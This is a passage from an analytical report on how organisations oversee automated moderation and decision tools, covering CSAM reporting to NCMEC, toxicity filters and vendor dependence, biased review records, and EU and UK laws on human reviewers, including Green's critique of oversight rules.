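| The flag is true, but the report lacks the facts needed to act | The only IP address is ten years old | The time and IP address of the upload, or details of the victim |
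| The flag is true, but the officer may not inspect the file | The file matches known CSAM, but nobody at the platform opened it | A warrant, or an identical file that police may view |

An explanation of the model's output would help mainly with false flags. If a report showed that a classifier had judged the person to be under 18 from their appearance, an officer would know to check the person's age. If it named the hash list and indicated whether the match was exact, the officer could judge how far to trust the match. These details matter because false flags can be common when software scans mostly innocent files.

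Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* lists what makes a report actionable: information about the offender and the victim (especially their locations), the file or chat itself, and the time of the incident. Only the platform has most of this information. If the platform leaves it out, even a perfectly accurate detector could produce useless reports, and explaining why the software flagged a file won't supply a missing IP address. A perfectly accurate detector would also keep flagging memes, because they do meet the definition.

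Explanations have a limited effect on whether an officer may open a file. In Florida, the officer's knowledge that a person had once reviewed an identical image helped the prosecution. In New York, which is in the Second Circuit, the same knowledge could support a warrant application but would not remove the need for a warrant.

An unopened file in a report may turn out to be a picture of an adult. If an officer needs a warrant to open the file, they cannot find this out until a judge approves one. The warrant requirement protects the suspect's privacy, but it also delays the discovery that the suspect did nothing wrong.

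### What has changed since 2024

The REPORT Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, extended the time that platforms must keep reported material from 90 days to a year, giving local officers a much better chance of getting the rest of the account. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, written by one of the Stanford authors for Tech Policy Press, also lists a recommendation about the legal position of cloud providers among those at least partly met within 100 days. NCMEC had been unable to use commercial cloud services for CyberTipline files, which made it harder to run tools such as age classifiers.

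The Act also requires platforms to report child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children, and NCMEC has published guidelines to help them comply. Reports of enticement rose by 158% in 2025, to 1.4 million. Many such cases depend on messages rather than images. At the time of the Stanford study, the form had no field for chats, so some platforms attached them as files. If nobody at the platform had read the attachment, police might need a warrant to read it.

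NCMEC had added a box for AI-generated material by early 2024. It also began letting platforms bundle reports of viral content, which helps explain why the number of reports fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. A drop in reports may therefore mean less duplication rather than less abuse or weaker detection.

By the end of 2025 NCMEC had labelled 77.1 million files, which its systems can recognise when someone reports them again. At the time of the Stanford study, NCMEC was planning to use such labels to direct police from an unopened file to an identical one they could already view. That would reduce the need for warrants without requiring anyone at the platform to look at the image again.

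In 2025, NCMEC still could not tell where the offence had occurred in more than 10% of the reports it received from companies. Amazon's AI division sent over 1.1 million reports, about 5% of all company reports, about possible CSAM in data for training AI models. These reports contained no actionable information about an offender or victim. NCMEC named 12 companies that gave no adequate location in more than half of their reports. By early 2026, three of them (Amazon's AI division, Grindr and X.AI) were sending significantly better reports.

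## Organisations with no technical staff

NCMEC struggled to keep its technical staff, but many organisations that use classifiers have never employed anyone who could test one. A hobby forum may have one volunteer administrator, a public broadcaster may have student assistants moderate its comment pages, and a city department may use whatever classifier its software supplier provides.

### The work that continues after the purchase

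Suppose a regional public broadcaster buys a filter that flags toxic comments under its news stories. Its part-time moderators know the region and the house rules well. But the filter also needs work outside moderation that engineers or analysts would do at a large platform, such as watching for *drift*, the loss of accuracy as language, users or the model change.

| Job | Question it answers | What happens if nobody does it |
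|---|---|---|
| Test the filter on local comments | How often is it wrong here? | Staff have only the vendor's figures and their own impressions |
| Set thresholds | Which mistakes are worse for us? | The vendor's defaults decide |
| Watch for drift | Do scores still mean what they did last year? | A change in the model looks like a change in users' behaviour |
| Investigate complaints | Do these mistakes share a cause? | Staff correct single cases and the cause remains |
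| Question the vendor | What can the filter not do, and what has changed? | Staff discover limits and changes by accident |

Some administrators test a filter and set its threshold alone. One example involves a plugin for the forum software Discourse, which sends posts to Perspective and flags those with high toxicity scores for moderators. According to Discourse's instructions, the plugin worked only in English. One administrator tried it in Portuguese, which Perspective had begun to support, and reported that it worked perfectly. A quick trial can show that a filter responds to Portuguese, but not how often it is wrong. If it misjudged one comment in ten, someone who tried ten comments would have about a 35% chance of seeing no mistakes.

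The instructions suggest warning people before they post if their post scores 0.85 or higher, and say that a threshold above 0.9 should flag only highly toxic posts. If the scores were calibrated, a review threshold of 0.9 would suit a forum that considers a needless review nine times as bad as missing a toxic post. Few forums would choose that deliberately. Perspective's scores are not calibrated, so 0.9 may still be sensible for some forums, but an administrator who can't measure the results can't tell whether it suits theirs.

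*Securing Federated Platforms* (Roth and Lai, 2024) compared the moderation tools of 12 social media services and drew on group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers. It focused on federated networks such as Mastodon, in which independently run servers exchange posts. At the time, Mastodon's built-in tools did not let moderators block harmful links or match known abusive images automatically.

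Better tools would help these volunteers but would also give them more to maintain. Roth and Lai point out that a detection rule can work one day and fail the next, and that models can start to flag too much or too little. According to the interviews, federated platforms broadly lacked the capacity for continuous monitoring. The study was mainly about spam and coordinated manipulation, where opponents change tactics to avoid detection, so a filter for ordinary insults probably degrades more slowly.

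### Settings and error rates that customers cannot see

Small organisations have good reasons to buy their tools. *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem* (Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus, 2025) notes that young companies can now start detecting abuse long before they could afford to build their own software. However, a bought tool has many decisions built into it that the buyer may never notice.

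OpenAI's free moderation service gives text or images a score in each of 13 categories, along with a yes-or-no flag. In an example from the service's documentation, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. The documentation does not list the thresholds. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a customer asked whether a score above 50% for sexual content meant pornography or a woman in a short skirt. Another user replied that customers had to guess the cut-off.

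Customers can ignore the flag and set their own thresholds, but OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that rules based on scores may need recalibration. A customer without an analyst to check the thresholds after each upgrade can either use thresholds that may be out of date or rely on OpenAI's flag without knowing its cut-off.

A score of zero can be misleading too. The service checks for hate, harassment and several other categories only in text, so an image sent by itself scores 0 in all of them. An administrator who sees that a racist cartoon scored 0 for hate could easily assume that it had been checked for hate. Another part of the response lists which kinds of input each score covers, but someone has to know that it is there and what it means.

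Perspective had a similar limit, which was undocumented. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, or roughly the first 80 words in English. If a comment was polite up to that point and then made a threat, only the polite part would be scored.

Customers can't work out from published test results how often the flags will be wrong on their own sites. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* reports how the model performed on publicly available data in September 2024. Its measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all possible thresholds, which is useful for comparing two models on the same data. But the broadcaster needs the precision at one threshold, given the share of its own comments that are harmful, and nobody can calculate that from the published figure.

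Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that no comparable evidence exists for closed competitors. So a customer who leaves Perspective because of its bad press could end up with a tool whose faults are just as serious but unknown.

### When a service changes or closes

Jigsaw's closure of Perspective at the end of 2026 will affect many organisations that had no part in the decision. In its notice, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI, falling demand for a separate toxicity tool and a change in its own mission. It accepted requests for access or a larger quota only until February, and it leaves customers to find a replacement among the tools that Perspective inspired.

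Perspective was always free and, at its peak, handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues argue that offering it for free encouraged people to adopt it and left them without an alternative when its only funder withdrew.

A newspaper with engineers can run Perspective and a possible replacement on the same comments for a month, compare their mistakes and choose a new threshold. A volunteer who runs a forum may not hear in time that Perspective is closing. One administrator wrote on Discourse's support forum that they had noticed the closure by chance while switching off the plugin. Discourse said it had been contacting customers. Anyone who misses the news could find an empty moderation queue in January and wrongly conclude that the forum has become more civil.

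Discourse now recommends a feature in which a language model judges posts by the community's instructions. This may well be an improvement, because administrators can describe their rules in plain words and recent language models are far more capable than Perspective. But one administrator, who wrote that an older Google model was no longer good enough for the community and that Perspective was the only toxicity tool left, was told that the Google model was several versions out of date. Administrators who use language models therefore have to keep up with new releases. They also decide what counts as toxic when they write the instructions, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track changes to such instructions no more carefully than they did with earlier models.

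Carrying over an old threshold to a new filter can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a forum gets 5,000 comments a day and its old filter flagged 100 of them. If the new filter flags 400 at the same threshold, the volunteers will notice within hours because they can't keep up. If it flags ten, they may welcome the lighter workload, and toxic comments could stay up for months before anyone suspects the filter.

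A service can also change while it is still running. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a recent version of Perspective to rescore text from the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, and the models' toxicity ranking changed. They could detect this because they had the texts and the earlier scores, so a forum that keeps only a list of removed posts could not repeat the test.

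Non-profit services can disappear too. We Distribute's *IFTAS is In a Funding Crisis* describes two services run by IFTAS, an organisation that supports volunteer moderators. One detected and reported CSAM on federated networks, and the other, FediCheck, kept servers' blocklists up to date. Server operators consistently told IFTAS in surveys that detecting and reporting CSAM was their greatest need. But according to IFTAS's *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*, its 2025–26 budget including the CSAM service was $1.2 million, and it had no committed funding to sustain its work. A large part of the budget was for legal work and human review, so cheaper software alone would not have closed the gap.

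IFTAS (2025) announced in March that it was discontinuing both services. It published FediCheck's code, so others can continue the work if they have someone to run and maintain the software, though this is probably hardest for the volunteers who most needed the service.

Paying customers can find it too costly to switch vendors. Shulruff and colleagues describe how newer vendors sell whole suites of tools that a company can use to write its rules, review posts and report to regulators. Much of the company's other work then depends on the vendor's software. Most of the surviving detection start-ups founded in the mid-2010s now belong to platforms or later vendors, so a small customer may end up dealing with a company it never chose.

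### Twelve moderators try a new tool

Public institutions that host discussions also worry that people may see the removal of a comment as state censorship. In August and September 2021, researchers in Germany watched 12 people try an AI-supported moderation dashboard designed for such institutions. The participants included civil servants, student assistants from public broadcasters' news sites and professional moderators of citizen consultations. Each moderated a copy of a real debate about equality between men and women while thinking aloud, and then answered questions. The sessions lasted 80 minutes on average.

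The classifier scored about 65% on a combined measure of precision and recall, averaged over toxic and harmless comments. The researchers told participants that an AI assessed the comments, but not how accurate it was.

All 12 welcomed software of this kind but wanted to make the final decision themselves. Most assumed it worked like a filter for forbidden words. Moderators who believe this may look for an offensive word to explain each flag and dismiss a correct flag on a sarcastic comment because they can't find one.

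Participants had no error rate for the tool, so they judged it by what they could see. They compared its flags with other users' reports, their colleagues' opinions and the organisation's guidelines. One lost confidence in the AI after noticing a spelling mistake in the dashboard, and another wanted to know who had developed it. A third stopped relying on the recommendations after disagreeing with three of them. That is a harsh test, because a tool whose flags were right 80% of the time would still have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least three of its first ten wrong.

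The participants also compared two possible additions. Five preferred highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier, four preferred a button for telling the AI whether they agreed, and three wanted both. Four of the 12 did not realise that the button was for giving feedback. Participants liked the highlights partly because they would have less to read, but the experiment with Wikipedia comments suggested that reading less is also a danger.

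Participants wanted transparency so that they could check individual flags, read faster, understand and improve the algorithm, and explain decisions to users and the wider community. These aims are reasonable, but none requires measuring how often the tool is wrong. The study was about acceptance, so it did not test whether the dashboard improved decisions. The participants' institutions had also already expressed interest in trying the software, and less willing staff might have been more critical.

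### Oversight that stops at approval

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching a database and then filling in a form. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) examines whether public bodies could oversee agents. The researchers interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. They found the officials through a certificate course on AI that Schmitz coordinated, so the six probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues.

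The agencies had specialists in data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of whom could veto a project. Teams consulted them at particular moments, such as when a project began or needed a new kind of data. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects beforehand to avoid trouble. After approval, agencies generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task. Only one official mentioned an AI-specific body with formal authority. Outside the digital units, staff had few digital skills and heavy workloads, and saw overseeing an imperfect tool as an extra burden.

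This arrangement may catch faults present at approval, but not those that develop later. Schmitz and colleagues argue that AI agents will make the problem worse, because agents act too often for staff to consult a separate unit each time. The departments that use agents would therefore have to do much of the oversight themselves, with training and some central supervision. This is a prediction, since the interviews were about how agencies oversee existing digital projects. More hopefully, officials who had worked in mixed teams of specialists and project staff reported greater success.

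*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. An outside contractor developed Avola, which applies legal rules that people have written into it and does not learn from data. The study had eight participants: four municipal employees, two researchers from municipal ombudsmen's offices, which handle complaints against the city, and two people from civil society organisations. None of them was a caseworker, so the study can't show how caseworkers use the tool.

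The researchers first used the city's public register of algorithms to map who controls Avola and who finds out about its mistakes. Six participants then corrected and extended the map in workshops. Finally, using a method from safety engineering, the researchers listed harms to prevent, such as the wrongful refusal of benefits, and worked out which missing or mistaken actions could lead to each one.

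In one scenario, a woman's government records are out of date, so Avola wrongly recommends refusing her benefits. Her caseworker trusts the recommendation because the tool applies the law. The woman complains, and the city sends the complaint to her caseworker. Unless someone compares it with other complaints, nobody will notice a common cause or tell the contractor that anything needs fixing.

De Troya and colleagues did not observe this, and they found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. But the city's own assessment of the risks to those rights shows that it did not track error rates. When asked how it measured errors, the city answered that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers attribute this to a lack of expertise or resources, citing an interview with one of the city's staff for algorithm governance.

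The city doesn't know Avola's error rate because nobody was responsible for measuring it. A specialist could read every rule in Avola, so the cause isn't the kind of complexity found in a neural network. Errors may well be rare, and the contractor may have tested Avola thoroughly, but the city can't know that without counting the errors.

### Why the records look better than the tool

An organisation that counts how many flags its moderators overturn can still overestimate its filter's precision. Suppose the broadcaster's filter flags 1,000 comments and 400 of the flags are wrong. If the moderators overturn 100 of the wrong flags and uphold the other 900 flags, the records will show a precision of 90%, although the true precision is 60%.

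If q is the true precision, c is the share of wrong flags that moderators overturn, and they uphold every correct flag, then

recorded precision = 1 − c(1 − q)

In the example, this is 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.9. The filter looks better when the moderators check less carefully. A team that overturned 300 of the 400 wrong flags would record a precision of only 70%, and its manager might conclude that the filter had got worse. The filter can also get worse without the records showing it. If the true precision fell to 50% while tired moderators overturned only a fifth of the wrong flags, the recorded precision would still be 90%.

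Missed comments are even harder to see because moderators never review them unless somebody complains. Suppose the filter also missed 600 comments that broke the rules and readers reported 60 of them. The filter caught 600 of 1,200 violations, a recall of 50%, but according to the records it caught 900 of 960, or 94%. Meta's claim that its systems find over 90% of most kinds of content it acts on before users report it is the same type of figure, and it excludes harmful content that nobody finds.

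The moderators' decisions may also become training or test data. Suppose the vendor tests two new models on the 1,000 flagged comments and treats the moderators' decisions as correct. A model that flags all 1,000 will agree with the moderators on 900. A perfect model will flag only the 600 real violations. It will agree with the moderators on those and on the 100 flags they overturned, a total of 700. The vendor would therefore choose the first model, even though it wrongly flags 400 comments.

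Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar mistake by researchers who used Perspective's scores to label training data and then used Perspective again to grade the resulting models. A model that had learned Perspective's biases therefore scored well for reproducing them. These researchers had plenty of technical expertise, so expertise does not prevent the mistake unless someone also collects independent judgements.

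### What expertise changed in American cities

No study appears to measure whether organisations with technical staff make better decisions than those without when both use the same tool. The closest evidence comes from interviews about how cities buy AI. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities, held between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

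Employees who were new to AI often did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Better questions did not always help, because many vendors refused to provide basic information, including accuracy for different demographic groups, and often said it was their intellectual property. When a vendor did report a figure, staff could not always interpret it. A privacy specialist whom the study calls Jennifer asked how her department could know whether a vendor's R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, was good.

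Some cities tested systems themselves. One had bought a gunshot detection system, and the vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance. City employees devised their own measures and monitored the system. An official elsewhere saw such tests as protection against vendors who report only favourable results. Many other participants thought monitoring was the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to look for failures that could lose it the contract.

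Reviewers needed authority as well as expertise. In one city, where policy required a review of any AI purchase, an IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Cities could acquire free and cheap tools without any review because the tools cost less than the threshold for purchasing rules. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already used. One city that needed help from a vendor discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

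Johnson and colleagues therefore show that some cities could find out more about their tools than others, but they do not show that residents of those cities got better decisions. The sample leaned towards large cities, which may also have more money and bargaining power, so the differences may not be due to technical staff. The experience of better-staffed organisations suggests that technical staff help to a limited extent. Wikimedia's engineers could fix the Italian model once volunteers had found the problem with "ha", yet Meta, with far more engineers, had a bug that more than doubled its mistaken removals.

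A company that supplies many small forums could test this by giving a random half of them an analyst's help with testing and thresholds for six months, while the rest used the same filter without help. People who know each forum's rules could then judge a sample of comments from both groups without knowing which forums had received help. The sample would have to include comments that the filter had not flagged, or the study would miss the errors that are also missing from the forums' own records.

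## Laws that rely on a competent human reviewer

European law often lets an organisation use an algorithm as long as a person can correct it. The most relevant EU laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the AI Act, which places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The laws differ in what they require of the person and which tools they cover.

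| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20(6) | A user complains about a platform's moderation decision | Qualified staff supervise the decision on the complaint |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone | Software may not decide alone, with some exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 4 | An organisation supplies or uses AI | It helps its staff learn about AI |
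| AI Act, Article 14 | A supplier sells a high-risk system | The design lets people understand and overrule it |
| AI Act, Article 26(2) | An organisation uses a high-risk system | It assigns competent people to oversee the system |

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 lets users complain when a platform removes a post, hides a comment, closes an account or refuses to remove something. Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

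The rule takes effect only after a complaint, so the article does not require human review when a platform first removes a post. It also does not define "appropriately qualified", so the term might cover a moderator who speaks the dialect of a post but cannot interpret an error rate, or an engineer who can interpret the rate but does not speak the dialect.

Small platforms are exempt to avoid disproportionate burdens (Council of the European Union, 2022). The EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

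### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Removing one comment will rarely have such effects, but closing an account that provides someone's income might.

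Read literally, the article would let an organisation avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

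If a recruiter rejects every applicant whom a vendor's software scores below 60, then by the same reasoning the score may be the decision, even though the recruiter issues the rejections. But the Court did not say how much reliance is too much, and, as with the Spanish police, a high rate of agreement alone cannot prove that a person relied too much on the software.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company may be able to meet this requirement by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by merely supplying a complicated formula. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it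 to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

This right belongs to the person the system judges, not to the operator. Operators could still benefit, because a company that must tell a customer what would have changed the score can also tell its own staff.

The UK inherited Article 22 but rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The UK's data protection regulator had taken a similar view of the old wording. In 2020 it warned that a decision does not fall outside Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of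 Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021).

The 2025 Act also made it easier to use decisions with no human involvement, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn about such a decision, contest it and have a person intervene. UK law defines human involvement more explicitly than the GDPR does, but allows more decisions to be made without it. The EU may change its own rule through amendments to the GDPR that the Commission proposed in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

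### What the AI Act requires since July 2026

Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

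Article 4 already applies, and it covers moderation tools whatever their level of risk. It also covers people who use AI on an organisation's behalf, which should include moderators at an outsourcing firm. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now handles enforcement for AI built into the largest platforms and can fine a platform for breaching any provision that applies to it. But a company could probably satisfy Article 4 with a short course, even if its moderators learned nothing useful.

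The European Commission's *Article 14* sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This last requirement may achieve little, since the research Green reviews found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

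The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2026 amendments left both articles unchanged but delayed their application until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

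The list of high-risk purposes includes employment, essential public services and law enforcement, so it can cover software that ranks job applicants, helps to decide on benefits or assesses someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Content moderation is not on the list, so Articles 14 and 26 will not normally apply to a toxicity filter. They could apply to software that monitors and evaluates moderators, because that is an employment purpose.

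For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person confirmed 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would confirm only 9%. But if the same resemblance fooled both people, the second check would add nothing. EU or national law can waive the requirement for the police where it would be disproportionate.

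### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who also ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, argues that such rules can do harm. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the ground that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes.
3. People mostly cannot do this reliably.
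4. Oversight rules therefore leave much of the risk in place while making the algorithm look safe enough to use.

A survey of 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents found that 20 restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined "meaningful" precisely.

For the third step, Green cites cases of people trusting an algorithm too much and of people wrongly overriding it. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A more general reason for doubt is that organisations usually adopt an algorithm because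 it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

This step seems too strong as a general claim, since Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners resisted many wrong scores. But the argument still holds if some reviewers catch mistakes and others do not, because both arrangements would satisfy a law that merely requires a reviewer.

Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the reviewer almost never disagrees with the system, but a low override rate can also mean that the system is usually right. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer would overrule it in 5% of cases. If a reviewer overruled it in 20% of cases to meet a regulator's expectations, at least three-quarters of those overrides would be mistakes.

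Green finds a similar difficulty in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so one that never changes a sentence is useless. If the court did not trust the score to change sentences for the better, the judge's discretion was a poor reason to allow it.

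Green would require a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency would then have to open the justification to public review and get approval before using the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the agency. However, the proposal could share the weakness of the German agencies whose oversight largely ended at approval, unless someone repeated the review as the algorithm and its users changed.

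### A reviewer with time and authority

The main reply to Green is that nominal reviewers fail because of the conditions they work in, which organisations can change. The European Data Protection Supervisor accepts many of the criticisms but takes this more hopeful view in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Drawing on earlier research, it lists four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

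A reviewer can have formal authority without much freedom to use it, as happened in Poland's employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The failure of oversight there is weak evidence of what advisers with more time and support could have done.

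Other evidence suggests that better conditions for individual reviewers would not always be enough. In experiments by the Commission's research centre with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, some saw recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others saw recommendations from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but management set targets that rewarded them for the number they processed, so many notices went out without proper review.

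The reply is right that a trained reviewer with time and authority differs from someone who approves 1,500 items a shift. But this doesn't answer Green's complaint, which is that the law lets organisations proceed without proving that they have good oversight. Article 26 partly addresses the complaint by requiring that the people assigned to oversight have competence, training, authority and support, but it does not require anyone to measure whether they catch mistakes.

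### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the reverse, in which a person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for a failure. That person had little control over the system but was the last to handle the decision.

Green describes a case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed how officers had investigated. The police chief also blamed "sloppy" work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers should have looked for more evidence, but they had not chosen such an unreliable tool.

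Commercial moderators are in a similar position. A supervisor in India told moderators to delete every word that the software highlights. If a moderator does so, any wrongful deletions will count as the moderator's errors. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the platform answerable to regulators, but that does not stop an employer from penalising the moderator.

Operators should keep some responsibility, because having to justify decisions can make people check advice more carefully. A fair rule would hold them responsible for what they could control. It is reasonable to hold a moderator responsible for a careless decision if they had a minute, the full thread and permission to disagree. If they had 19 seconds and no thread, an investigation should start with whoever set the quota and designed the screen. The TechDispatch likewise recommends that organisations look for the causes of a failure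 in the whole system before they blame the person supervising it.

### Supervising the system instead of every post

If hurried reviewers catch few mistakes, sending them every complaint may be a poor use of their time. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), the legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the DSA does not require a human to review every complaint. Article 20(6) refers to "supervision", which could mean overseeing the process. Under recital 58, an introductory passage of the law, complaint systems should be "subject to human review where automated means are used", which grammatically applies to the systems rather than to each complaint.

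They propose that a smaller, better-paid group of experts examine representative samples of decisions, work out what causes the mistakes and correct the software. People would still handle the most serious cases. For example, anyone about to lose an account should generally be able to communicate with a human. Experts would also move to wherever the need was greatest, such as political misinformation before a close election.

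The legal case is plausible but not conclusive. Article 20(6) also says that the *decisions* must not be solely automated, which is hard to reconcile with letting software settle a complaint that no person has seen. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

The practical case depends on how many mistakes share a cause. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 complaints a month, of which 20,000 are justified. Reviewing each one for 19 seconds takes about 528 hours. If the hurried reviewers recognise half of the justified complaints, they correct 10,000 mistakes. In the same time, experts could spend five minutes on each of 6,333 randomly chosen complaints. Even if they judged all of these correctly, they would directly correct only about 1,267 mistakes. The software would have to recognise 47% of the other justified complaints to match the hurried reviewers.

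That is realistic if many of the mistakes come from one misunderstood word, since one fix could correct thousands of them and prevent more the next month. It is much less likely if each mistake comes from a different private joke. The comparison also leaves out complaints that the reviewers or the software wrongly accept.

Platforms could also adopt only the cheaper half of the proposal, dismissing their reviewers without hiring the experts, which would leave users worse off. Meta and TikTok are already replacing human review with software, and the system-level reading would give them a legal argument for going further.

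### What a small organisation would have to show

The evidence a small organisation must provide depends mostly on what it uses the tool for. A forum run by a small company is exempt from Article 20 of the DSA. The AI Act's duties for users of AI probably do not apply either if one person runs the forum purely as a hobby, because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use.

The regional broadcaster with a toxicity filter would have to prove little more. The DSA does not count a comment section as an online platform if it is only a minor addition to a news service, and the filter is not high-risk under the AI Act, which leaves only Article 4 of that Act. The broadcaster could comply by holding a session on what the scores mean and which languages the filter handles badly, and keeping a record of it. It would not have to check how many of its flags are wrong.

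A small recruitment agency that ranks applicants with AI will face much stricter rules from December 2027, because Article 26 of the EU AI Act has no exemption for small organisations. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart proves they have assigned oversight properly. The Act does not prescribe particular evidence, but some kinds would be more convincing than others.

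| Requirement | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A job title | The reviewer knows the jobs and can say what the ranking leaves out |
| Training | A certificate from a general AI course | Practice with cases that this software got wrong |
| Authority | A sentence in the company's policy | Records of the reviewer overruling the ranking without needing permission |
| Support | The vendor's telephone number | Enough time for each applicant and someone who answers technical questions |

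The agency would not need an engineer on staff to produce any of the better evidence, but it would need the vendor's help with the training. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the system, and monitor how the system works. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to state in the instructions how accurate the systems are. This should help buyers like the American cities whose vendors refused to provide such figures, but it gives buyers of toxicity filters no right to them.

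The agency's duty to monitor is based on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions do not require it to measure errors among its own applicants, it may be able to comply without doing so. If the vendor put the software on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design later, the agency may not have to meet these requirements. Public authorities that use older high-risk systems have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

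## Practices that improve decisions without specialist staff

A small organisation may be able to comply with the law without learning how often its tool is wrong. Its staff can still find out, and they can change how they use the tool without changing the model. Most helpful practices require time and subject expertise rather than engineering. The evidence for them is uneven because researchers have tested some on toxic comments and others only on tasks involving meals, birds or X-rays.

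### Rules for when the model may act alone

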